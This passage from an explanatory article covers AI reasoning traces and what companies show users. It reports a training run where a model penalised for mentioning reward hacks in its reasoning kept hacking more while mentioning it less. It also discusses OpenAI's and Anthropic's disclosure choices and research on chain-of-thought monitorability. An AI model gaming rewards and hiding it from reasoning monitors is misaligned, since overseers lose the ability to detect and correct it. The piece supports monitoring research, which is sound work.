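| All hacks | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |

Hacks the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while those it did mention fell by only 10%. The much bigger fall in hacking words suggests the model also wrote less about the hacks it did mention. Somebody reading the traces would have thought the problem was shrinking when it was growing.

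In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the thoughts, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This supports Google's view that pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run.

This was one small run, and it concerned shortcuts, not factual claims. Still, a model under similar pressure might let the retracted study influence its advice about the tablet without mentioning it. It might also check less, since it can't write that a study has been retracted without mentioning the study.

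### What users see and what companies keep

A company can keep a dropped claim from users by changing what it displays, without training the model to alter its reasoning trace or editing the stored copy. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it hid the raw reasoning from users, partly because it wanted to monitor that reasoning for signs of manipulation. Monitoring would work only if the model could express its thoughts unaltered, so OpenAI decided not to train the reasoning to follow its policies or please users. It did not want users to read reasoning without that training. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage.

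When Anthropic let users read Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thoughts in February 2025, it gave reasons for and against doing so. It said that visible thoughts make answers easier to check and let researchers look for contradictions between a model's thoughts and its answers. It also said that the thoughts can be wrong or half-formed, lack Claude's usual character, and may not show what actually produces the answer, and that people could use them to get around Claude's safeguards.

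Neither company said it worried that users would believe dropped claims more, although Anthropic's remark about half-baked thoughts comes close to saying so. OpenAI's reasons also depend on who the reader is. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes open-weight models that sort content by a policy the operator supplies, and that do provide their full reasoning. A moderator who wants to know why the model flagged a post needs to see the considerations it rejected as well as the one it settled on.

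Safety researchers want to keep raw reasoning readable for similar reasons. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that one AI agent now typically checks another's actions and reasoning, but that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening.

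For the hay fever tablet, a company could show users a short note about the retraction and keep the full trace. If a regulator later asked why the chatbot hadn't mentioned hearing loss, the company could show that the model had found the study and had a good reason to ignore it.

The drawback is that outsiders would need the company's cooperation. If DeepSeek had kept its traces private, Qiu and colleagues would have had to ask the company they suspected of censorship for the evidence.
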